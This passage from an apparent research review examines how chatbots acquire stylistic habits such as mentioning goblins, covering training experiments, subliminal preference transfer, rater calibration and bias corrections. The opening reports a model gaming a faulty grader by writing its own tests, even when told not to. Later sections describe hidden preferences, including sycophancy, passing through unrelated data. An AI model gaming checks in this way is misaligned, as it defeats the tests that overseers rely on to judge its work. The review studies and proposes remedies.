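They also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning, this time targeting reward hacking instead of goblins. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error. Without the penalty, the model cheated on 42% to 55% of problems, depending on the system prompt, and it cheated just as often when the prompt told it not to. With the penalty, it cheated on at most 0.2% of problems under every prompt and kept its gains in accuracy. The standard penalty on drift from the reference model also stopped the cheating,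 but it kept accuracy close to the level before training.

In the SFT test, goblins survived under the training prompt, but in the reinforcement learning test, the cheating disappeared even under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model try cheating too rarely for training to reward it. That would not work as well for goblins in ChatGPT, because it was already mentioning them before GPT-5.1.

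### Why OpenAI's goblins spread further

The habit's confinement to the playful prompt seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that goblin mentions rose by similar relative proportions with and without the Nerdy prompt. Part of the conflict arises because narrowness is measured as a difference in percentage points, which is large whenever one rate is high and the other is near zero. OpenAI's habit would also count as confined, since in live use a Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to mention a goblin as any other response. The ratio in the second-stage training above was about 160. The measure doesn't explain the whole conflict, because GPT-5.5 produced more goblin mentions than GPT-5.4 without ever offering the Nerdy personality.

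Reinforcement learning may spread a habit to other prompts more than SFT does. The reward hacking that Qwen learned under a programmer's prompt appeared under every prompt in the test, including one that forbade it. This evidence is only suggestive, because reward hacking also spread much more easily than goblins when both came from SFT. No run in these experiments rewarded goblins under a playful prompt, which would settle the question. A second reason to suspect reinforcement learning is that it teaches a model to write normally under other prompts only if normal writing earns a higher reward there. If the other rewards did not penalize an occasional goblin, training would not have discouraged the habit under those prompts.

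The model's history is another possible explanation. ChatGPT used "gremlin" and "goblin" under ordinary prompts well before the Nerdy reward could have shaped GPT-5.4, and in the two-stage experiment, a habit spread more readily when the default persona already had it. But the first stage of that experiment left goblins in over 40% of answers, while at most about 1.3% of ChatGPT's answers outside Nerdy could have mentioned one. It is unknown whether such a rare habit has the same effect.

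The simplest way for the habit to reach later models is through recycled answers. If a developer takes a rollout written under the Nerdy prompt, drops the prompt and uses the answer as an SFT example, the next model learns to mention goblins as part of its ordinary behaviour. The experiment under "You are a helpful assistant" was much like this. It paired a playful mentor's answers with a generic training prompt, and the goblins spread. OpenAI does not say whether its recycled examples kept their original prompts. Recycling could explain the goblins in GPT-5.5, but not a simultaneous rise with and without the prompt during a single reinforcement learning run.

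Zhao and colleagues also used models much smaller than large commercial ones, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the computing resources needed by restricting how the weights can change. A large commercial model may divide its personas differently.

### Swapping example answers between base models

Itzhak and colleagues studied cognitive biases by swapping instruction data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, rather than varying the prompt as Zhao and colleagues did. They call this method cross-tuning. The datasets were Tülu 2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, a huge collection of short language tasks. They trained each combination three times, which gave them 12 models to compare.

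They then represented each model by its scores on 32 biases and grouped the models in two ways, by base model and by dataset. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits by comparing each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other. It is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by dataset 0.028, and at random 0.014.

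So the base model mattered more, but even its score of 0.104 is low. Models with the same base were on average only 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. With a more detailed profile that scored each scenario separately, the dataset also had a detectable effect (0.034, compared with 0.066 for the base). OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so something other than their pretraining text may have separated them. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in models that other people had built on Llama 2 and Mistral, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one pair of models.

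None of the 32 biases involves vocabulary or sentence patterns, and the study left out preference data, so it can't compare raters' influence with pretraining's. In Huang and Cai's sycophancy results, a shared base model did not determine which questions a model gave in on, which is another reason not to extend the conclusion to style.

In the goblin experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained two unrelated models on the same goblin answers, which is half of a cross-tuning study of style. Under the helpful-assistant prompt, the two models used the word "goblin" at almost the same rate, 56.0% and 60.1%. This is hardly surprising, because every training example contained the word. A full test would use examples with a slight stylistic leaning and check whether a base model that already writes playfully picks up that leaning more strongly.

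### A liking passed through unrelated data

The bold text and the goblins were visible in the training data, but in subliminal learning a model acquires a preference from data that never mention it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Experimenters give a "teacher" model a system prompt telling it to love an animal, such as owls, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a "student", which begins as a copy of the same model, on the numbers without showing it the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl, and it may bring owls into answers to everyday questions.

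In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how a student model can pick up a teacher's preference for owls from numbers the teacher wrote. The teacher's prompt shifts its activations in a particular direction, which makes it talk about owls and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires much the same shift, and so the same preference. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference.

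This also explains why the teacher and the student usually need the same base model. In a different model, the direction for owls has different side effects, so training on the teacher's numbers doesn't push the student toward owls. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals on one model, and preferences for four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer from teacher to student. For these four, adding the corresponding direction to the model's activations also had no effect on its preferences. The researchers did not test goblins, but they did test some styles, for example by shifting a teacher's activations towards pirate talk or Shakespearean English. The more effectively a shift changed the teacher's writing, the more strongly the student adopted the style.

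The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights without LoRA. Feng and colleagues showed that training all the weights can also produce the effect, but requires more data. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the most restrictive form of LoRA named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained on all its weights. With 500,000 sequences, the student trained on all its weights also acquired a strong preference for cats.

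A hidden preference can be as closely tied to the system prompt as the visible goblin references were in Zhao and colleagues' work. Nief and colleagues trained a student model, under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student then named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 13.0% without a system prompt and 0.9% under the model's standard one.

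Preference labels can also transmit a hidden preference. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an unbiased student model write five number sequences for each prompt. A judge, another copy of the same model, picked the sequence whose probability rose most when the judge's prompt told it to love cats. After DPO on these labels, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's, and with the labels reversed it was 7.9 points lower. The effect was weaker for pandas. Counting mentions of cats in the chosen and rejected answers would not have revealed the bias, because the answers were number sequences.

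This route depends on a judge that shares the student's internals, so human raters are unlikely to pass on a preference this way. The labels also came from the judge's probabilities, not from written verdicts, and Magistrali and colleagues have only preliminary results for judges that write out their choice.

Human labels can still transmit a preference that the raters never had, if a model selects which labels to use. Feng and colleagues tested a method called logit-linear selection, which gives each existing preference pair the score

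w = [ln P(chosen | owl prompt) − ln P(rejected | owl prompt)] − [ln P(chosen) − ln P(rejected)].

A preference pair scores high if a prompt to love owls makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on the highest-scoring pairs from public collections, including votes on Stack Exchange, made a small OLMo 2 model favor owls. The experiment selected among the pairs without changing the voters' labels.

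Unlike the number sequences, pairs selected this way also affect other models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same small model to select 25,000 preference pairs that favoured sycophancy from a set of 740,000. Every student model tested became more sycophantic after training on these pairs than after training on a random selection.

In the standard theory, a higher β, meaning a stronger penalty on drift, weakens a habit. But Feng and colleagues found that students barely acquired the liking for owls at a β of 0.02, and that raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. The theory applies to prompts that the reward covers, whereas the owls appeared in answers to unrelated prompts. Feng and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty discourages a model from memorizing individual pairs and favours simple changes, such as a general fondness for owls.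 Zhao and colleagues' penalty confined the goblin habit because it applied directly to answers under the default prompt.

GPT-5.5's SFT examples contained the goblin words themselves, so subliminal learning is not needed to explain why the model used them. It matters more after a developer deletes those words from the examples. If the remaining examples come from a model with a strong tendency to mention goblins, and the next model is trained from the same base model, it could still pick up some of that tendency.

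## Trials of rater calibration and label correction

Suppose a developer discovers that its raters favour answers that mention goblins. It can calibrate the raters by changing their guidelines, examples, training or selection, or it can keep their votes and correct for the bias afterwards. Either approach would also test whether the raters' preference contributed to the model's habit of mentioning goblins.

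### Calibrating raters

Most of what developers have published about calibration is description or advice. Lambert explains that a company buying preference data agrees on detailed instructions with the vendor, then refines them during the first weeks of a contract that might last six weeks. This process misses some problems, such as sycophancy, which often falls outside the criteria a developer would think to give raters.

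Rater instructions differ in how they treat style. In a human evaluation in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters had to judge correctness first and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have contributed to the participants' strong preference for lists. Neither study compared different instructions, so neither can show how much the instructions mattered.

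Many developers also check how often raters agree with researchers or with each other. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cutoff when choosing raters for InstructGPT, an early assistant. This may bring the raters' taste closer to the researchers'. Checking whether raters agree with each other is riskier, because a shared bias increases agreement. Suppose two versions of an answer are equally good and each rater picks the goblin version 90% of the time. Two raters then agree on 82% of such pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% if neither had a preference, so a developer who kept the raters with the highest agreement would favor those who like goblins.

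The best experiment on training raters had people judge routes in a simple computer game rather than writing. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned participants to three groups of ten and had each person compare 50 pairs of routes taken by a delivery vehicle. One group learned to judge a route by the points it collected, another by how far it fell short of the best possible decisions, and the third learned no rule. Both trained groups followed their rule significantly more closely than the untrained group did (p < 0.01).

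The effect was less reliable in other conditions. When participants learned a rule in one game and then judged routes in another, only the points rule carried over. The researchers suspect that the harder rule had tired people out. Rewording the question, without any training, worked only for some rules in some settings. Closer adherence to a rule also didn't always produce a better reward function. Votes from people trained on the harder rule produced a better one, but votes from people trained on the points rule gave comparatively poor results.

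Training can change how people vote, but it is much easier to teach them to count points than to ignore style. One proposal is for raters to judge each quality separately, so that a pleasant style cannot raise the score for accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) tested this and found that it significantly improved the evaluations made by AI judges, particularly of factual accuracy, but not those made by crowdworkers.

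Another option is to recruit different raters, since the choice of raters can change the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from a dataset about harm, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. But *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that even carefully selected and instructed raters have views about language that other users may not share.

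No published trial appears to have measured whether guidelines or training change raters' preferences about style, let alone whether the resulting model writes differently. Such a trial would randomly assign raters to ordinary guidelines or to guidelines to disregard wording, show both groups the same counterfactual pairs, and train a model on each group's votes. It would need about 6,800 votes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in preference from 52.4% to 50%, even if every vote were independent. The new guidelines might fail because people can't deliberately disregard a preference they don't know they have. Juzek and Ward suspect that the link between feedback and word choice has been hard to see because raters prefer certain words only slightly.

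### Adjusting votes by regression

Correction after the vote has a longer public record, mainly in chatbot rankings. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe an adjustment that the site introduced in August 2024. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, with a strength s for each chatbot in place of a reward for each answer. The adjusted ranking adds terms for differences in style. With length alone, it is

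log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + w × d,

where d is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and w is the effect of length on votes. The regression estimates w and all the strengths together.

For example, suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes when their answers are equally long, and in 65% when A's answer is three times as long. The log-odds are 0.20 and 0.62. In the second case d is 0.5, so w = (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.5 ≈ 0.84. If A writes the much longer answer in three-quarters of the comparisons, it wins 62.5% of all votes, but the adjusted ranking uses its 55% win rate at equal length.

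The real adjustment also covered headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies a similar method to votes cast during ordinary conversations. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of careful thought.

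Li and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment is observational. If A's answers are longer because they explain the reasoning, some of its extra votes reflect better answers, and the regression wrongly attributes those votes to style. The adjustment also changes only the ranking. To change how a model writes, a developer has to build a correction into training.

### How bias-adjusted DPO works

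Bias-adjusted DPO (Ferrara et al., September 2026) accounts for individual raters' biases in direct preference optimization. The developer first specifies an attribute that a program can detect, such as any mention of a goblin. The method then gives each rater k a bias parameter θ_k, the amount that the attribute adds to an answer's reward for that rater.

For a prompt x with a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, ordinary DPO calculates how much training has favoured the winner so far:

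u = β × {ln[P₁(y_w | x) / P₀(y_w | x)] − ln[P₁(y_l | x) / P₀(y_l | x)]}.

As before, P₀ is the reference model, P₁ is the model in training and β is the strength of the penalty on drift. The loss for this comparison is −ln σ(u), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Bias-adjusted DPO changes it to

loss = −ln σ(u + θ_k Δ).

Δ is +1 if only the winner has the attribute, −1 if only the loser has it, and 0 if both or neither have it. The developer trains the θ_k along with the model and discards them at the end.

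The extra term changes how strongly each comparison affects the model. In ordinary DPO, the weight of a comparison is σ(−u), which is 0.5 at the start of training. In the adjusted version it is σ(−u − θ_k Δ). For a rater with θ_k = 1, the starting weights are as follows.

| Comparison | DPO | Bias-adjusted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner mentions a goblin | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Only the loser mentions a goblin | 0.50 | 0.73 |
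| Both or neither do | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When two answers are otherwise equally good, this rater chooses the goblin version 73% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, the 73 wins and the 27 losses each have a total weight of about 20 (73 × 0.27 and 27 × 0.73). They cancel, so the model learns nothing about goblins from this rater. In ordinary DPO, the wins would total 36.5 and the losses 13.5, and goblins would become more common.

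### Trials with simulated and real raters

Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on the 60 simulated raters whose preference for women's names had a strong effect under ordinary DPO. The answers came from a public dataset, and each ended with a signature when the test required one. Two thirds of the raters also preferred first names more common among Black Americans, while the other third had the opposite bias. The reference model used each group of names about equally often, so any imbalance had to come from the votes. The table shows the probability that a small Qwen model assigned to each kind of name.

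| Training | Women's names | Black-coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Adjusted, both attributes declared | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Adjusted, only gender declared | 0.84 | 0.99 |

With both attributes declared, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift in this model and in Llama 3.1 8B. A reward model scored the answers about as highly as those from ordinary DPO. The estimated biases of individual raters correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98.

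These results come from a favourable test, because the simulated raters voted according to the formula that the method assumes, and real raters may not. MultiPref, the public set of human comparisons, provides a harder test. It records who cast each vote, and after removing ties Ferrara and colleagues had 30,847 votes from 227 people. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer.

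Ordinary DPO had lengthened the Qwen model's answers by 96 tokens. The adjusted version removed 45% to 51% of this increase, and results for Llama were similar. The rest of the increase may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes better. The adjusted version also did not correct pairs with a smaller difference in length, so the model could still learn from them to write longer answers.

To test whether the bias itself had gone, the researchers compared how well each model's preferences predicted new votes on pairs where one answer was long and on pairs where the answers were similar in length. A model that has learned to favour length should do better on the first kind. For Qwen, this advantage was 13 percentage points after ordinary DPO and at most 2 after the adjusted version. R-DPO, an older method that applies a fixed penalty to length, removed 77% of the added tokens but overcorrected,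 so the model tended to favour the shorter answer. With the penalty at its originally published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and Markdown became more common than under ordinary DPO.

Accounting for who cast each vote made little difference to the trained model. A single bias parameter shared by everyone worked about as well as a shared average with an adjustment for each person. Giving each of the 227 people a separate parameter worked much worse, removing only 17% of the added length, because training updated each parameter only on that person's votes. The model's input doesn't include who voted, so it can learn only the bias that raters share. Methods designed for disagreement between raters fail for a related reason. One such method, which gives more weight to whichever group the model fits worst, removed none of the added length on MultiPref, where most raters shared the bias.

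### Shared bias and real value

Ferrara and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can learn from votes. Let δ(x, y) be 1 if an answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Choose any number c, and make two changes:

r(x, y) becomes r(x, y) + c δ(x, y), and every θ_k becomes θ_k − c.

Adding c to the attribute's value and subtracting c from every rater's bias θ_k towards it leaves the probability of every vote unchanged, because votes depend only on the sum of the value and the bias. The votes therefore can't determine the average of the θ_k, though they do determine every difference θ_j − θ_k if enough comparisons overlap to link all the raters.

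Suppose one rater's votes imply that a goblin adds 0.9 to an answer's reward, and another's imply that it adds 0.5. Each row below fits their votes equally well. The last column gives the result of the log-odds formula with β = 0.1 and a starting rate of 1%.

| Real value of a goblin | First rater's bias | Second rater's bias | Goblin rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1% |
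| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 92% |

The first rater is always 0.4 more favourable to goblins than the second, but we cannot tell from the votes whether goblins should appear in 1% of answers or 92%. With another 10,000 raters like these, we could measure their preference more precisely, but all three explanations would still fit. Adding raters with different tastes would reveal disagreement, but not who is right. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that votes from people known to be unbiased could resolve the question, but someone would first have to decide which people are unbiased.

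Asking raters about their preferences can provide information that their votes don't. In a preregistered experiment in *From Weights to Words* (2026), a program inferred each participant's preferences from their choices and described the three strongest in words. The participant then confirmed or rejected each one. A rater who had often chosen goblin answers could therefore say that the goblins should not count. But a preference as slight as 52.4% would probably not be among anyone's three strongest.

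Without such information, bias-adjusted DPO treats nearly all of the shared preference as bias, so the model stays close to the reference model's rate. This happens because the bias parameters start at zero and change quickly, so they account for the shared preference before the model does. When Ferrara and colleagues made the Qwen model learn four times as fast on the same votes in a test with LoRA, the share of the shift removed fell from 93% to 72% for women's names and from 84% to 55% for the other attribute. Staying close to the reference model also preserves any habit it already has, so if goblins entered through SFT examples, the method would leave them there.

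A developer can instead choose a target rate t. If the model currently has the attribute at rate p, the necessary change in reward is

c = β × {ln[t / (1 − t)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]}.

Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the Qwen models that had learned to favour certain names. They used no votes, only the models' own answers with the names swapped. The calculated change reduced the share of women's names only to 74%, but when they increased the change to allow for incomplete training, the share averaged 50% across three models.

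An even split is an obvious target for names. For a model that mentions goblins in 60% of its answers, a target of 1% gives c = −0.5 and a target of 0.1% gives c = −0.73. No calculation shows which target is better, so the choice depends on how the developer thinks a chatbot should sound. A target for the overall rate also treats a goblin in a fantasy story the same as a goblin in advice about a database. Ferrara and colleagues consider target rates unsuitable for length and formatting because neither has an obviously fair value.

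### Raters' taste and users' taste

Coyne distinguishes three reasons for consulting raters. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement to more cases than its staff could handle, provide evidence about something else, or have authority to decide because they represent the public. Coyne places style mainly in the first category, because no fact determines whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and a company has a right to decide its own product's style. Raters may also provide evidence about what customers like.

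When raters stand in for the developer, it makes sense to test them against the developer's answers and drop those who disagree. But this screening removes evidence of users' tastes, so a company that selects raters for agreement with its staff cannot cite their votes as proof that users like goblins.

Under Coyne's argument, companies may choose a style, but most also want users to enjoy it. In the Manning edition of the RLHF textbook, Lambert defends style as something people value in its own right. Lambert thinks Llama 3 did well in Chatbot Arena because it had a more enjoyable personality, and that making a model more fun is a real benefit. On this view, removing every shared preference for a style would make the product worse.

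Users also differ from one another. Scale AI's voters had a median age of 31, and 88.6% had a college degree. Only 8.6% lived in Africa, where most of Juzek and Ward's participants came from. If half of a chatbot's users love goblin metaphors and half dislike them just as strongly, the average preference is zero, and a single default can't satisfy both groups. One solution is to predict each person's preferences separately, which Movva and colleagues did with some success by estimating how much individual raters cared about particular features. Another is to let people choose a personality, as OpenAI did with Nerdy, although Nerdy's goblin metaphors also appeared outside that personality.

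A developer may also deliberately overrule users. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When they changed the labels on the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. This is good evidence that correcting labels can change the result of training, but they had a clear reason to call those votes wrong. A preference for goblin metaphors is much harder to call wrong, at least until people have seen the same metaphor many times.

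### Features that nobody declares

Regression and bias-adjusted DPO correct only the attributes that someone has listed, and before 2025 nobody would have listed mentions of goblins. Chatbot Arena's first adjustment covered length and Markdown. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended it to emojis and sentiment after newer models had begun to sound more emotional. In the test with names, leaving one of the two attributes undeclared kept it at 0.99 and also removed most of the correction for the other.

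A developer who noticed the goblins could easily declare them, since a program only has to search for the word. But if 1% of answers mentioned goblins, a dataset the size of MultiPref would contain only about 600 votes comparing an answer that did with one that didn't. The standard error of the estimated preference would be about 0.08, nearly as large as the 0.096 that corresponds to a 52.4% preference. Bias-adjusted DPO could still cancel whatever preference those votes showed, but the developer couldn't tell whether raters really liked goblins.

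Votes between answers that don't mention goblins could also make goblins more common, by favoring playful answers. Declaring playfulness a bias would prevent this, but it would defeat the purpose of a personality meant to be playful.

For OpenAI's goblins, it isn't clear whether there were any votes to correct. A developer could treat an AI judge as a single rater and estimate its bias in the same way if it compared pairs of Nerdy answers. But if it scored each answer separately, the method would have no comparisons to reweight.

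## Trials of repairs to reward models, training text and outputs

A developer with no votes to correct can still repair the reward model, the training text or the model's outputs. Only repairs to the reward model or the training text can also test whether that source contributed to a stylistic habit.

### Subtracting a bias from the score

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from five reward models, four recent and one from 2023, without retraining them. A reward model computes its score from the activations of its last layer. To find how the models represented hedging, the researchers compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with direct versions of the same answers. They subtracted the average activations for the direct answers from the average for the hedged ones and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction p. For any new answer with activations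 h, they computed the score from

h − (p · h) p,

which is h without the part that lies along p. They call this mechanistic reward shaping.

Before the repair, the reward models were on average 22.6 percentage points less likely to prefer a correct answer to a wrong one if the correct answer was hedged. Afterwards, the average penalty was close to zero (−0.4 points).

The results for length show that an earlier repair had gone too far. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school arithmetic problems with correct answers that were either of similar length or padded to nearly three times that length. The 2023 model chose the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was short and 83.7% when it was padded, so it was mostly rewarding length. Developers had trained the newer models on data meant to discourage this, and all four penalized padding. The Allen Institute for AI's model chose the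 correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was short and 56.2% when it was padded. Subtracting a length direction raised its accuracy with padded correct answers to 75.5%.

The repair lowered general accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% on a standard test when the researchers combined several corrections. How much it would help an assistant is less clear, because nobody trained one on the corrected scores. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to arithmetic problems, removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the 2023 model accounted for all of the gain.

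The method worked poorly on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise get right, the model preferred agreement 24% to 63% of the time. Subtracting a direction for agreement often removed useful agreement too. After the subtraction, the Allen Institute's model accepted a user's correct suggestion 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%, on arithmetic problems it would otherwise have got wrong. It accepted wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%.

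A developer could use counterfactual pairs to find a goblin direction in the same way. But if the reward model represented goblin metaphors mainly as playfulness, subtracting the direction would also remove the reward for playfulness. A successful subtraction would show that the bias was in the scores, but not whether it came from raters, an AI judge or the underlying language model.

### A preference for one model's style

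Fein and colleagues also found a bias that may come from the models used to write answers in preference data. For 4,800 answers by 24 language models, they measured the probability each of ten models assigned to the answer, relative to the other nine. They then correlated this relative probability with the reward.

The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to score answers higher when Qwen2.5-7B assigned them unusually high probability (correlations of 0.18 to 0.37). This preference for one model's style did not extend to its whole family, since all five correlations were negative for the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

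One explanation is that reward models learn the style of whichever models wrote the winning answers. Raters might choose those answers for their accuracy, and the reward model might then give higher scores to similar phrasing. The raters' votes would be part of the cause even though the raters had no preference for the phrasing.

That explanation can't account for the 2023 reward model, which is older than Qwen2.5 and so can't have learned from its answers. Qwen2.5-7B may simply assign good answers higher probability than weaker models do, and the study did not control for answer quality. The finding makes the choice of models used to write answers a plausible but unproven source of stylistic bias.

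### When a corrected reward strengthens another habit

Correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama assistant by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length:

corrected reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

The researchers did four training runs at each of three λ values (0, 4 and 8). As λ rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the assistant's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

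With λ at zero, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the length penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and reward models already score confident answers higher. In this experiment, the overconfidence appeared only when the developers added the penalty, though an outsider might blame raters for it.

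They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of substitution, even if testers know the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on what the assistant already tends to write. Suppose a developer removes a reward for goblins but leaves one for gremlins, equivalent to the 52.4% preference. By the log-odds formula with β at 0.02, gremlins would appear in 55% of answers if the assistant originally mentioned them in 1%, but in only 1.2% if it originally mentioned them in 0.01%. The corrected reward model would get the same test results in both cases.

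An older correction for length cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a mixed set of prompts. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, four recent reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them reward correlated more strongly with length than before. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

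### Filtering and rewriting example answers

The most direct test of whether example answers cause a verbal tic would be to remove the tic from them, retrain the model and count how often the tic still appears. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for overused words. OpenAI filtered creature words from its training data, but it removed the reward that favored them at the same time.

The phrase "testament to" is a good candidate for a trial of filtering training text. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) counts it 222 times per million words in English text by language models, compared with 7 in a human reference collection. It is rare or absent in the base models' text and appears mainly after instruction tuning. The proposed explanation is that developers train on answers from other models, which passes the phrase from one model to the next. If so, filtering it from the instruction-tuning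 examples should greatly reduce its use.

Olmo 3's lighthouse stories would be even easier to test because the training data are public. Hamilton and Mimno found their 11 overused words in only 3,053 of 78,958 post-training stories. The words appeared in 20.4% of the stories in one dataset for training models to follow several constraints at once, compared with 2.6% of the stories derived from a large collection of real chatbot conversations. A developer could delete the 3,053 stories, or only those from the sources where the words are most common, and retrain the model.

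The filter might still fail. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models towards the safest material and away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories. In that case, a model trained without lighthouses might settle on another harmless setting, such as a windmill. The owl experiments also showed that a tendency can pass through text that doesn't contain the word, so filtering out the word may not remove the tendency.

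Rewriting the examples has a different risk, because the new text has stylistic biases of its own. For instance, the GPT-4.1 answers in Olmo 3 Instruct's examples could have passed on GPT-4.1's heavy use of em dashes.

### Annotating the training text

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the variety of the pretraining text by separating the choice of what to write about from the writing itself.

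They had a language model label passages of pretraining text with short tags, such as a topic, a location or a character's name. They placed each passage's tags before it and trained new base models on the result. In SFT, each example contained a prompt, the tags for the answer and the answer, but the training loss ignored the tags. The model therefore learned how to write an answer to fit given tags without learning which tags the examples favoured. In use, it writes its own tags first and then an answer to match. If z stands for the tags, the intended probability of answer y to prompt x is

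P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z),

summed over all possible tags. R, the choice of tags, comes from pretraining, and Q, the way of answering, comes from SFT.

The table gives the diversity of stories that begin "Once upon a time", measured by entropy. Entropy is higher when stories are spread more evenly over the possibilities. Springer and colleagues averaged entropy over eight attributes, including location, genre and the main character's name.

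| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After SFT with annotations | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

Annotation prevented about 85% of the loss of diversity in the largest model, (8.30 − 6.88) / (8.56 − 6.88), and 73% and 56% in the two smaller ones. Average scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests stayed within about 1.5 points of those for ordinary training. The main drawback is that developers have to annotate the text and pretrain a model on it. When the researchers applied only the second step to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model, diversity reached just 7.06.

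Diversity also fell after ordinary SFT, which uses no preference labels or reward, and this suggests that training examples alone can reduce it. To test the role of the examples directly, Springer and colleagues trained models on about 200,000 short stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics, so a narrow set of examples is enough to make a model's stories more alike.

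This repair may do little to reduce mentions of goblins, because the tags describe subjects, places and people, while OpenAI's models mostly mentioned goblins in metaphors about something else. A model could choose a new topic every time and still use a goblin metaphor.

### Suppressing listed phrases

Repairs to the output start from a list of unwanted phrases. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compiled such lists by comparing 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model with human text. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do.

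Banning "catatonic" by blocking its first token, "cat", also blocks every other word that starts with that token. The Antislop sampler instead waits until the model has written a complete phrase from a list of unwanted ones. It then goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of the phrase's first token and samples again. When set to ban phrases completely, it removed every listed phrase, and an AI judge rated the writing slightly better. However, generation slowed by 69% with 1,000 phrases on the list and by 96% with 8,000.

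To avoid this delay, Paech and colleagues also trained the model not to use the phrases. Each training example stops just before a listed phrase would begin, as in "Once upon a time, Princess". Here the rejected token begins "Elara", and the preferred tokens begin alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Their method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), stops widening the gap once the alternatives lead the rejected token by a set margin, and it penalizes changes to the scores of all other tokens. The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B.

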